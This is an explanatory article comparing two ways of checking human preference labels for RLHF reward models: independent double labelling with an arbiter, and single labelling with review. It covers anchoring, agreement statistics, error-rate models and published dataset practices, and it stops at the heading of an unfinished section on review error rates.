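# Two independent labels or one label and a review: anchoring, deference and error in human preference data

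## Preference labels, reward models and the two workflows

A large language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it a good assistant. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person, called a labeller, reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The prompt and its two responses are a preference pair, and the choice is a label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of labels so that it can score any response. They then train the language model to write responses that score well.

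Labellers get some pairs wrong because they miss a false claim in a fluent answer, get tired or click the wrong button. To catch these errors, a developer can pay a second person to look at each pair, in one of two main ways. In independent double labelling, two people label the same pair without seeing each other's answer, and a third person, the arbiter, decides the pairs on which they disagree. In review, one person labels the pair and a second, the reviewer, sees that label and approves or changes it. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing the two directly on preference pairs, so the case for either depends heavily on results from other labelling and checking tasks.

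### One pair through both workflows

Lambert gives an example pair of responses in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A explains that molecules in the air scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". Most people would choose A, but suppose the first labeller is in a hurry, likes B's relaxed tone and picks B. That choice is the first label, the judgement recorded before anyone else has looked at the pair.

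Under independent double labelling, a second labeller opens the same prompt and the same two responses without seeing the first label. She picks A. The software detects the mismatch and sends the pair to an arbiter, whose choice of A becomes the final label. If the second labeller had also picked B, B would have become the final label and no arbiter would have looked at the pair. Projects can let the arbiter see the two labels or have the arbiter judge afresh. An arbiter who sees them at least sees one vote for each response.

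Under review, the second person opens the pair with B already marked as the better response. She can approve B or change it to A. Her decision is final, and there is no third person.

The table sets out the four possible cases, taking A as the right answer throughout.

| First labeller picks | Second person would pick alone | Final label under double labelling | Final label under review |
|---|---|---|---|
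| A | A | A | A |
| B | A | Arbiter decides | A if she goes by her own judgement, B if she follows the label |
| A | B | Arbiter decides | B if she goes by her own judgement, A if she follows the label |
| B | B | B | B |

Neither workflow catches a mistake that both people would make on their own. The workflows differ only where the two people would disagree. In those cases, a reviewer who follows the first label lets the first labeller's mistakes through, but she also avoids changing a correct label to a wrong one.

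*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) calls the arbiter's work adjudication and the reviewer's work validation or manual inspection. Projects often combine the two. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, uses two annotators working blind, followed by a chain of reviewers. The vendor for *HelpSteer* (2023), an open dataset of rated responses, put every annotation through at least two human reviews.

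### How a reward model learns from the final label

Very little of what the labeller thought reaches the reward model. Many projects collect graded answers, from "slightly better" to "much better", but Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce them to a single bit recording which response won. The winner need not be good, or even correct, only better than the other response on the screen.

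To get from wins and losses to scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p and assumes that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, and divide top and bottom by e^r(A), the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

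The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, a large positive difference gives nearly 1, and a large negative one gives nearly 0.

If a half-trained reward model scores the scattering answer at 1.5 and the vague answer at 0.5, the difference is 1. Since sigmoid(1) is 0.73, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the scattering answer is 73%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference.

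Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more probable by reducing a loss, which for each pair is −log P(winner preferred to loser). If the final label is A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. A training step that moved the two scores to 1.9 and 0.3 would raise the probability to 0.83 and cut the loss to 0.18. If the first labeller's B had passed the check, the loss would instead be −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training would move the scores the other way, in favour of the vague answer.

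The formula treats every choice as a noisy measurement of a single underlying quality. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It works least well for pairs where people want different things from an answer.

### Anchoring and deference

The reviewer who opens the sky pair with B already marked may approve that label simply because she thinks B is better. In that case, she would have picked B without seeing a label.

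The label may also have changed her preference. She looks for what the first labeller liked in B, begins to find A stiff, and ends up sincerely preferring B, although she would have chosen A by herself. This is anchoring, in which a label someone has already seen influences their own judgement. The term goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which applied it to numerical estimates. People who start from a given number adjust away from it too little. In the best-known demonstration, people who had watched a wheel of fortune stop at 65 gave a median estimate of 45% for an unrelated quantity, and people who had watched it stop at 10 gave 25%. A preference label is a choice between two responses and offers no number to adjust from, so we should not expect an effect of the same size.

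The reviewer may also think throughout that A is better and still approve B. She may do this because the first labeller is more experienced, because she doubts herself, or because changing the label means writing a justification and she has two hundred pairs to get through. Letting a label stand despite disagreeing with it is called deference.

In all of these cases, the project's records contain a first label of B and a final label of B. To find out whether the reviewer really agreed, a developer needs to know what she would have chosen without seeing the first label. The developer can have her answer before the label appears, or estimate her answer from comparable reviewers who never see it. Even this does not separate anchoring from deference, because in both cases a reviewer who would have chosen A records B. To tell them apart, the developer would also have to learn what she privately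 thinks after seeing the label.

Easier corrections or better incentives might lead a deferent reviewer to give the better answer, because she still has it in mind, but an anchored reviewer has lost it. Where only the final label matters, a single number, the following rate d, can cover both anchoring and deference. It is the share of cases in which the reviewer's final label copies the first label, regardless of what she would have chosen alone.

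### Agreement, kappa and approval

With two independent labels on each pair, a developer can measure how often people agree. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the two labels match. Here are invented results for 100 pairs:

| | Second labeller: A | Second labeller: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First labeller: B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

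The labels match on 80 pairs, so raw agreement is 80%. Two people who tossed coins would match on about half, however, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each labeller picks A half the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick A on 25% of pairs and both pick B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

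Chance agreement depends on how one records the labels. Suppose the longer response appears equally often in positions A and B across the same 100 pairs, and we record whether each labeller chose the longer or the shorter one. If both chose the longer response on 75 pairs, both chose the shorter on 5, and they split evenly on the other 20, raw agreement is still 80%. But each labeller chose the longer response 85% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to 0.22. Most of their agreement came from a shared preference for longer responses. For reasons like this, Klie and colleagues warn that high agreement does not guarantee good labels, and they add that the usual verbal grades for kappa ("moderate", "substantial") have no theoretical foundation.

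Filtering also changes kappa considerably. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for two preference datasets, weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 for their dataset, but only after keeping the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs where even those three differed widely. A kappa calculated after such filtering no longer measures how well annotators agreed across all the labels collected.

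A reviewer's approval rate looks like raw agreement, since it too is the share of pairs on which two people end at the same answer. It mixes two quantities. Let g be the share of pairs on which the reviewer, working alone, would have matched the first label. If she is equally likely to follow the label whether or not she would have matched it, then

approval rate = d + (1 − d) × g

The approval rate alone gives neither g nor d. A rate of 90% could come from a reviewer who never follows and would have matched 90% of the labels independently, one who would have matched 80% and follows half the time, or one who would have matched 60% and follows three-quarters of the time. Independent labels estimate g directly.

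Approval also runs high because annotators can accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, the same four saw all the labels and explanations without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The original labels agreed poorly, with a score of 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several annotators. Yet at least two of the three other annotators approved 82.8% of the 1,933 labels with their explanations.

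Alpha and a percentage are on different scales, the sentences came from a collection chosen for disagreement, and this was not a preference task. The written explanations may also have persuaded people. Still, people answered different questions in the two rounds, and the same would be true with preference pairs, where "which would you choose?" is a harder test for a label than "does this choice make sense?" A reviewer can honestly approve a label that she would not have given. Doing so is deference if her instructions say to change every label she disagrees with, but it follows the instructions if they say to change only labels that nobody could defend.

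### Slips and differences of judgement

Nearly everyone would accept the same answer for the sky pair, but many pairs have no such answer. Zhang and colleagues collected real examples, including a prompt that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists things to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A labeller who wants help deciding may choose the long response, while one who wants a quick reply may choose the short one, and it is hard to say that either is wrong.

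"Error" in preference data can therefore mean two things. A slip is a label that goes against the guidelines or the facts because the labeller overlooked a wrong sum, misread the instructions or hit the wrong key. A difference of judgement is a label that other reasonable people disagree with. Weber-Genzel and colleagues separate the two by counting a label as an error if none of its explanations still convinces the annotator who wrote it. By this test, 188 of their 500 items had at least one error. People also differed for good reasons in the same data, so a dataset can contain both.

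The best evidence on why labellers disagree about preference pairs comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied two datasets, MultiPref and an unfiltered version of HelpSteer2. Labellers disagreed on 39% and 24% of all pairs, respectively. Preferred length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which some labellers miss and others weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have more than one cause, and the researchers assigned causes by reading the pairs themselves. Because they sampled only pairs on which labellers disagreed, these shares don't measure how often all labellers make the same labelling mistake.

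Disagreement between annotators is a good sign of a careless mistake only when there is a single correct label. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) includes this condition in its method. One remedy is to ask about correctness and preference separately. The annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle both images and text, first judge whether each response is correct and then which they prefer, so missed facts and differences in taste are no longer combined in one label.

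Whether a difference of judgement needs correcting depends on what the developer wants labellers for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labellers may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case any departure from what the designers would have said is an error, even on matters of taste. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check on labellers who stand in for the designers or report facts, but not on labellers who speak for a population whose members differ. The same applies to the second person in either workflow. If a company's guidelines ask for short answers, a reviewer who switches the necklace label to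 the 53-word response has corrected a slip. But if the labels are supposed to record what the public likes, she has replaced one person's taste with her own, and an arbiter who settles the same pair has the same problem.

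## How published preference datasets are labelled and checked

Teams that publish preference datasets rarely follow either workflow exactly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five independent labels on each pair and dropped pairs whose labels conflicted too much, so they needed no arbiter. Wang and colleagues kept that procedure for the larger *HelpSteer3-Preference*. *Cheems* combines blind double labelling with review. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave human labellers search engines and language models, then had models check tens of millions of further pairs.

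| Dataset | People per pair | Earlier judgements they see | How disputes end | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3–5 | None | Outlying labels or the whole pair dropped | Kappa 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3–5 | None | Same | Kappa 0.890 after filtering |
| *Cheems* | 2, plus reviewers for some | None for the first two; reviewers apparently see the label | Discussion, then escalation | 90% required of the first two |
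| Skywork-Reward-V2 (human-labelled part) | Not stated | Notes and some verdicts from language models | Pairs nobody can decide are dropped | People without language models matched the final human labels on 81% of objective and 76% of subjective pairs |

### From review to independent labels

The early general-purpose datasets had little checking. Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) relied on crowd-workers. Wang and colleagues blame its low quality on limited quality control and on the weak models that wrote the responses, though they were presenting a competing dataset. Some later teams replaced the crowd-workers with GPT-4, which made labels cheaper but made their quality depend on one model's judgement.

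Nvidia used human labellers for its HelpSteer series but changed how it checked their work. For *HelpSteer*, about 200 annotators took a training course and a test on 35 sample responses before they started rating. Their vendor, Scale AI, then reviewed the ratings. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Nvidia used about 1,000 annotators through the same vendor, collected up to five annotations per sample and kept the three that agreed most closely. It also removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the others.

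The two HelpSteer datasets are the closest published example of one team trying both approaches. Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained from Llama-3-70B on the first dataset scored no more than 60% on a hard set of chat comparisons, while one trained from the same model on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. But the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so we can't credit the improvement to independent labelling.

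### What HelpSteer does with conflicting labels

Annotators for the HelpSteer2 preference data score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to pick one response. Annotators can avoid choosing only by marking both responses as invalid.

The team then takes the three most similar scores for each pair. If they span more than two points, it discards the pair. Scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. If the three scores span two points or fewer, the team averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0. The team excludes pairs that end at 0 from the reward model's training data.

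Under the HelpSteer rules, whenever a training pair has three retained scores, all three favour the same response. Three scores within two points of each other can favour different responses only if they are all −1s and 1s, and any such mixture rounds to 0, so a two-to-one vote among the retained scores removes the pair. In double labelling, by contrast, the pair stays in the dataset when an arbiter settles a dispute two to one. Under the HelpSteer rules, a pair can also stay when a fourth or fifth annotator disagrees, if that annotator's score is dropped as an outlier.

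The limit on spread removed 10% of the pairs. Removing those that ended at 0, 22% of the remainder, left 7,118 pairs, or about 70% of the original set. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 on the raw scores to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second. Some of the deleted disagreements may have been differences of judgement. *HelpSteer2* acknowledges this problem for its ratings, where the team chose a two-point limit to balance removing noise against keeping data on which people reasonably differ.

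For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. They could search the internet but not use language models, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

The results also differed by vendor. Scale AI's annotators, who covered general, science and coding prompts, mostly gave firm preferences of around −2 or 2. Annotators from a second vendor, Translated, labelled the multilingual pairs, and their combined scores clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to judge more strongly, although easier multilingual prompts could also explain the pattern. If training is the cause, annotators who never see each other's answers can still share habits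 their vendor taught them. Those habits would affect which pairs are kept, since milder scores are more likely to end at 0.

### Cheems: two blind labels, then reviewers

*Cheems* gives the fullest account of a process that combines the two workflows. Its benchmark has five responses to each prompt. The team arranges these into five overlapping tasks of three responses each and gives the tasks to different annotators. The 29 professional annotators each complete about 40 of these three-way comparisons a day and can use whatever tools they need to check facts. The team does not report how many errors were caught at each stage, so we have to infer from the design what each stage can catch.

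Two annotators first label the same material blind and must reach 90% agreement. This exposes one person's slips, such as a missed false claim, because the other is unlikely to make the same slip. It can't expose a preference they share, such as the tendency in the *Cheems* data to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate.

When the two annotators' labels differ, they discuss the case and try to settle it by the guidelines, not by personal judgement. One may point out a fact that the other missed or a rule that the other misread. But the discussion ends their independence, and the more confident annotator may prevail even when wrong. Serious disputes that they can't resolve go to the data delivery team, then to data operations and finally to the developers, who are better placed to notice that the guideline itself is unclear.

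After the first two annotators settle the labels, the data delivery team verifies 30% of them, data operations verifies another 30%, and researchers validate the final results. A reviewer can catch a mistake that both annotators made, but 40% of labels reach the researchers without either team's check if the two samples don't overlap, and 49% do if each team samples at random from the whole set.

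*Cheems* calls these reviews "single-blind". This seems to mean that reviewers see the existing label, since the team says it wants to prevent "simple agreement". The team had too few experienced reviewers to label everything from scratch, so it chose this arrangement. To keep reviewers attentive, it mixes in samples with known answers and lets later reviewers reject what earlier ones approved. The known-answer samples can expose a reviewer who approves everything only if the label shown is wrong. They also can't reveal a mistake that all the teams share, because the teams agree on the known answers among themselves.

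The last check is for contradictions between comparisons. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking can satisfy all three choices, but each may look reasonable by itself, so a second labeller or a reviewer might not object. An algorithm finds these loops and treats the responses in them as equally good. About 20% of the human judgements on prompts from open datasets conflicted with the final ranking, as did 22% of those on real users' instructions. GPT-4o's judgements conflicted more often, at 26% and 32%.

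### Skywork-Reward-V2: labelling with help from models

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, most of them containing text written by language models. Each pair came with a recorded winner, and the researchers had to find out which labels to trust.

Before human annotators labelled a pair, language models wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, what a good answer needed and how to judge that particular pair. The annotators used these notes to choose the better response. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They could consult other models but could not leave the decision to them. To save time on objective questions, a model also marked each response correct or incorrect in advance, but the annotator still read the response "in general".

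That shortcut makes the work similar to review, with a model supplying the first judgement. The notes may also reflect an earlier judgement, because the models that wrote them were shown which response in each pair was the recorded winner. Their guidance could therefore favour that response even if the annotator never saw the old label.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, labelled the pairs over about nine months. They spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. If an annotator couldn't tell which response was better, the team discarded the pair. Liu and colleagues don't say how many people judged each pair, and they don't mention an arbiter in their protocol.

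To test how much the extra help improved the labels, the team had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. Labels made from the conversation and responses alone raised this to 71.4, labels made with the notes to 72.1, and labels made with the full set of tools to 74.2. Before this labelling, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may not be a real effect. The gain of 3.2 is much harder to dismiss. Giving the labeller better tools can evidently improve a dataset a good deal, but the experiment had no condition with a second labeller, so we can't tell from it which is the better use of money.

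The human labels also guided the language models. Over eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on model-made labels and tested it against the human ones. Wherever it did badly, they found up to eight similar pairs in the unchecked pool. Several language models then labelled those pairs, using relevant human-labelled examples, and the team combined the results. With human guidance and matched examples, this method reproduced 93% of the human labels on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 75% and 63% for language models without guidance. These figures measure agreement with the human labels, not accuracy. The people who made those labels had used language models, which gives an advantage to any method that also uses them.

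For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the team trained a separate reward model on the human labels alone. They kept a recorded label if this model and either the main reward model or the language models agreed with it. A reward model scores each response without being given the recorded label, so it can't defer to that label. It can still reproduce errors it learned from the human labels.

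The filter kept about 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. Liu and colleagues then reversed the labels on discarded pairs. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. Adding reversed pairs to the training data raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded pairs evidently had a clear winner but the wrong label, and deleting every disputed pair would have lost them.

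### What vendors and dataset papers disclose

Much less is public about checking at commercial suppliers. *HelpSteer* doesn't explain whether Scale AI's reviewers saw the original ratings or what happened when they disagreed with them. Its annotators also rated single responses rather than choosing between two. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also hire specialists to label data, either directly or through vendors. These companies disclose little about how they check the work.

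Academic papers often don't say how labels were checked or how disagreements were settled. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported human annotation or validation. Of the papers with manual annotation, 41% described a validation step, which could be anything from experts inspecting a sample to annotators checking the labels themselves. Among papers that had to combine several labels into one, 34% reported using a majority vote, 14% reported having a skilled person decide each item, and 46% did not clearly explain how they settled disagreements.

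The survey uses papers collected in November 2022, so it predates most of the datasets above. Its sample is also weighted towards popular datasets from leading conferences, where Klie and colleagues expect practice to be better than average. They rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of papers, although some of those teams may have done checks they didn't report. One researcher made all the ratings and went back over them several times, without a second labeller or an outside reviewer.

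Only 18% of the papers with human annotation estimated how many errors remained in the finished dataset. The median estimate was 6%, and the median sample was 200 items. An estimate of 6% from 200 items is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Even a larger sample can give a wrong estimate if the people inspecting it miss errors. For TACRED, a dataset about relationships between people and organisations, crowd-workers validated a quarter of the labels. Its makers then inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Other researchers later went through the whole dataset and put the rate at 23.9%.

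## The case for two independent labels and an arbiter

Independent double labelling can expose a labeller's mistake without anyone having to notice it, as a reviewer must. Suppose a tired labeller misses an invented date in a fluent answer and a colleague catches it. Their labels differ, so the software sends the pair to an arbiter, even though neither labeller had reason to doubt the other. Because they couldn't influence each other, the mismatch points to a slip or a difference of judgement. The software compares the labels on every pair, whereas reviewers often check only a sample.

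The same comparisons help a developer judge each labeller, which otherwise takes a lot of checking. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how many of an annotator's preference labels an expert would need to check to tell a committed annotator from one who sometimes picks at random. On three of four datasets, the expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels, even under very favourable assumptions. They consider this infeasible for annotators who label about 1,000 pairs a week. Double labelling already gives every pair a second label, although it comes from a colleague who may be no more reliable.

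### How many errors remain

Suppose each pair has a right answer, each labeller misses it with probability e, and one labeller's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. Both labellers are then wrong on a share e² of the pairs. Exactly one is wrong on a share 2e(1 − e), since either of them can be the one who errs. If the arbiter picks the wrong response on a share a of these disputed pairs, then

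final error rate = e² + 2e(1 − e)a

Suppose two independent labellers are each wrong 20% of the time and an arbiter is wrong 10% of the time. Out of 100 pairs, both labellers are right on 64, both are wrong on 4 and they disagree on 32. The arbiter gets 3.2 of those 32 wrong, so the final error rate is 7.2%. This takes 200 labels and 32 arbitrations, or 2.32 judgements per pair.

This is better than the arbiter would do alone, since she would get 10% of the labels wrong. But the error rate depends heavily on how well she settles disputes. If she were no more accurate than the labellers, it would be 10.4%, the same as for a majority vote of three labellers. If she could only guess, it would be 20%, the same as for a single label.

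### Mistakes that both labellers make

People who never see each other's answers can still get the same pairs wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between the two labellers' errors, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err on the same pairs. The formula becomes

final error rate = e² + ρe(1 − e) + 2(1 − ρ)e(1 − e)a

The first two terms together give the share of pairs on which both are wrong. With e = 0.20 and a = 0.10 as before:

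| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Labels agree | Final error rate | Judgements per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 68.0% | 7.2% | 2.32 |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 77.6% | 11.0% | 2.22 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 87.2% | 14.9% | 2.13 |

As the correlation rises, the project looks healthier because agreement goes up and the arbiter has less to do, but the final labels get worse. At a correlation of 0.3, four-fifths of the remaining errors are on pairs where the labellers agreed, so the arbiter never sees them. Even a perfect arbiter would leave 8.8% of the labels wrong. The workflow is also no longer more accurate than having the arbiter label everything herself, although it still takes far less of her time.

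A developer who sees only the agreement rate can badly underestimate the final error rate. If she observes 77.6% agreement and assumes that errors are independent, she will infer that each labeller is wrong on 12.9% of pairs and expect a final error rate of 3.9%, when the true figures are 20% and 11.0%. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, also warned that in medical diagnosis, positively correlated errors produce extra agreement, which makes the observers look more accurate than they are.

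Hard pairs are enough to create such a correlation. Suppose that on two-thirds of the pairs, each labeller is wrong 5% of the time. On the remaining third, the answer depends on a fact that neither has time to check, so each of them guesses. Overall, each labeller is still wrong 20% of the time. Both are wrong on 8.5% of pairs, a correlation of 0.28, even though each guess is independent of the other. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) reports a real case from a project to mark names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names.

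Hard pairs also make the arbiter's job more difficult. In this example, they are a third of all pairs but 72% of the disputed ones. An arbiter who gets 10% of ordinary pairs wrong may well do worse on disputed pairs, so a developer should measure the arbiter's error rate, a, on those.

Shared habits can do more damage than shared difficulty, because they push both labellers towards the same wrong answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the examples of labellers who prefer longer responses and labellers who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Walter and Irwig expected clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesises that raters who share policies, tools and schedules may also drift together. It proposes testing this by checking whether different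 raters' labels shift at the same time, for instance after a change in the guidelines.

Double labelling is therefore best at catching slips. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) uses a statistical method that requires independent coding errors, which essentially means errors that come from pure mistakes or inattention rather than from biases related to the content. Clear guidelines help because they leave less room for habit. It is uncertain how far preference labelling meets this condition. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and measuring the real figure would require a set of pairs with trustworthy answers.

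### Estimating each labeller's error rate

Labellers can be scored without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for patient records whose true entries nobody knew. Their method estimates the right answers and the error rates together, using each to improve the other.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all label the same 1,000 pairs. To keep the sums short, assume that each person's errors are equally likely in either direction. Here are invented results:

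| Outcome | Pairs | Error rate if the majority is always right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 510 | – |
| Ana differs from the other two | 110 | Ana 11% |
| Ben differs from the other two | 150 | Ben 15% |
| Carla differs from the other two | 230 | Carla 23% |

The majority gives us a first guess at the error rates, which we then use to estimate how often the majority is right. When Ana disagrees with the other two, either she is wrong and they are right, which has probability 0.11 × 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.072, or she is right and they are both wrong, which has probability 0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.031. So the majority is right in only about 70% of these cases, and we count the other 30% as errors by Ben and Carla. After we do the same for the other rows and recount everyone's errors, the rates become 12%, 18% and 28%. We repeat the two steps until the rates stop changing, at 10% for Ana, 20%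 for Ben and 30% for Carla. At those rates, Ana is right in almost half the cases where the other two outvote her.

Real data can show a similar gap between error rates measured against the majority and those estimated by the model. Walter and Irwig applied this kind of model to three radiologists who had read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Measured against the majority, the readers missed 15%, 25% and 16% of true cases. The model's estimates were 24%, 36% and 25%, though with wide margins of error because few of the men had the condition.

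The full method estimates a separate error rate for each direction, so it can detect a labeller who chooses the longer response more often than colleagues do. It can also overrule a majority. In Passonneau and Carpenter's worked example, two of three annotators choose category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of 11% because category 2 is four times as common and the dissenter is the most accurate of the three.

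Two people who label everything together don't provide enough information for this, because a disagreement between them doesn't show who was wrong. Walter and Irwig put the minimum at three observers if the analyst makes no further assumptions. A double-labelling project can get round this without a third label on each pair by rotating its labellers. If errors are equally likely in both directions and the batches are comparable, any two labellers agree at a rate that satisfies

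2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Ana and Ben would agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Carla on 66%, and Ben and Carla on 62%. That gives three equations for three unknown error rates.

All of this assumes that the labellers' mistakes are independent, given the right answer. Suppose Ben and Carla share a habit that makes them always give the same label, which is wrong on 20% of pairs, while Ana is wrong on 10%, independently of them. She then disagrees with them on 26% of pairs. The method estimates an error rate of zero for Ben and Carla and 26% for Ana, so the best labeller gets the worst score. Walter and Irwig warned of this too. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data and prompts. Treating the three votes as independent produces the opposite label from a model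 that allows for the dependence, even when the calculation uses each judge's correct error rates.

Some extensions relax the assumption. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, which makes the chance of a correct label depend on the item's difficulty as well as the annotator's ability. This helps with pairs on which people guess. It can't reliably identify a pair on which nearly everyone makes the same mistake, because the labels look just like those on an easy pair. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and AI models, allows for two explanations of agreement, correctness and shared bias, and updates them as new judgements arrive. With four or more labels per item, an analyst can test for dependence, but Walter and Irwig caution that the test may lack the power to detect it.

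Few dataset makers seem to use such models. Klie and colleagues surveyed hundreds of papers and found only three datasets whose makers reported combining labels this way. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the method to preference pairs with several labels each. They estimate each annotator's reliability, infer the preferred response and give a pair more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on it. They report better results than with standard training methods. However, if the annotators share a habit that misleads them, the method will give more weight to the pairs on which they were all misled.

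Huang and colleagues also assume that each pair has a true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer. On matters of taste, this assumption can make careful labellers look unreliable. If 60% of the public prefers response A, two attentive people drawn at random will disagree 48% of the time, and the method may count the minority's choices as errors. Some researchers prefer to keep such disagreements in the data rather than resolve them.

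### Whether the arbiter can be swayed

An arbiter who sees both labels may also be open to influence. She may side with the senior labeller if the screen shows who gave each label, or favour whichever label comes first. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with preference pairs. *JABER* notes that presentation order can sway AI judges, which matters if a model does the arbitration. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, but their concern was treating the senior's diagnosis as the correct answer, not influence on arbiters.

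We can at least work out the cost. Suppose that in a share s of disputes the arbiter adopts the senior labeller's choice regardless of what she would have picked alone, and otherwise uses her own judgement. If the senior labeller errs as often as the junior one, he is wrong in half of their disputes, so

arbiter's error rate = s/2 + (1 − s)a

With s = 0.3 and a = 0.10, the arbiter gets 22% of disputes wrong instead of 10%. If the labellers' errors are independent, the final error rate rises from 7.2% to 11.0%, the same as for a correlation of 0.3. The rates match because putting the arbiter's new error rate into the original formula gives the same expression as before, with s in place of ρ, so a swayed arbiter can undo the benefit of independent labels as much as correlated errors can.

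An arbiter shouldn't defer to a labeller just because he is senior, even when his seniority reflects real skill. Suppose the senior labeller is wrong on 10% of pairs and the junior on 30%, independently. They disagree on 34% of pairs, and the senior labeller is wrong in about a fifth of those disputes. An arbiter who is wrong in only a tenth of them should trust her own judgement. If she defers anyway, the final labels will also reflect the senior labeller's habits, such as favouring long answers, on some pairs where the junior labeller had resisted them.

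The objection is serious, but the arbiter, unlike a reviewer, sees one vote for each response. The project can also remove the other cues by hiding names and shuffling the order, or it can hide both labels. If it mixes some agreed pairs into her queue, she won't know which pairs are in dispute, and her answers on the agreed ones will give some indication of how often both labellers were wrong. But if the project hides the labellers' reasons, she loses useful information, such as where to look for the invented date that one labeller spotted.

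## The case for one labeller and a reviewer

A reviewer can use the first labeller's reading. If the first labeller notes that response B gives the wrong date for a treaty, the reviewer can look up that date, whereas a second labeller who works blind has to spot the mistake herself and may miss it. Checking a label should also be quicker than judging a pair afresh, which would let a few experts cover more pairs, and the first labeller can learn from the corrections. But the reviewer may accept the label she sees without checking it.

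### The error rate after review

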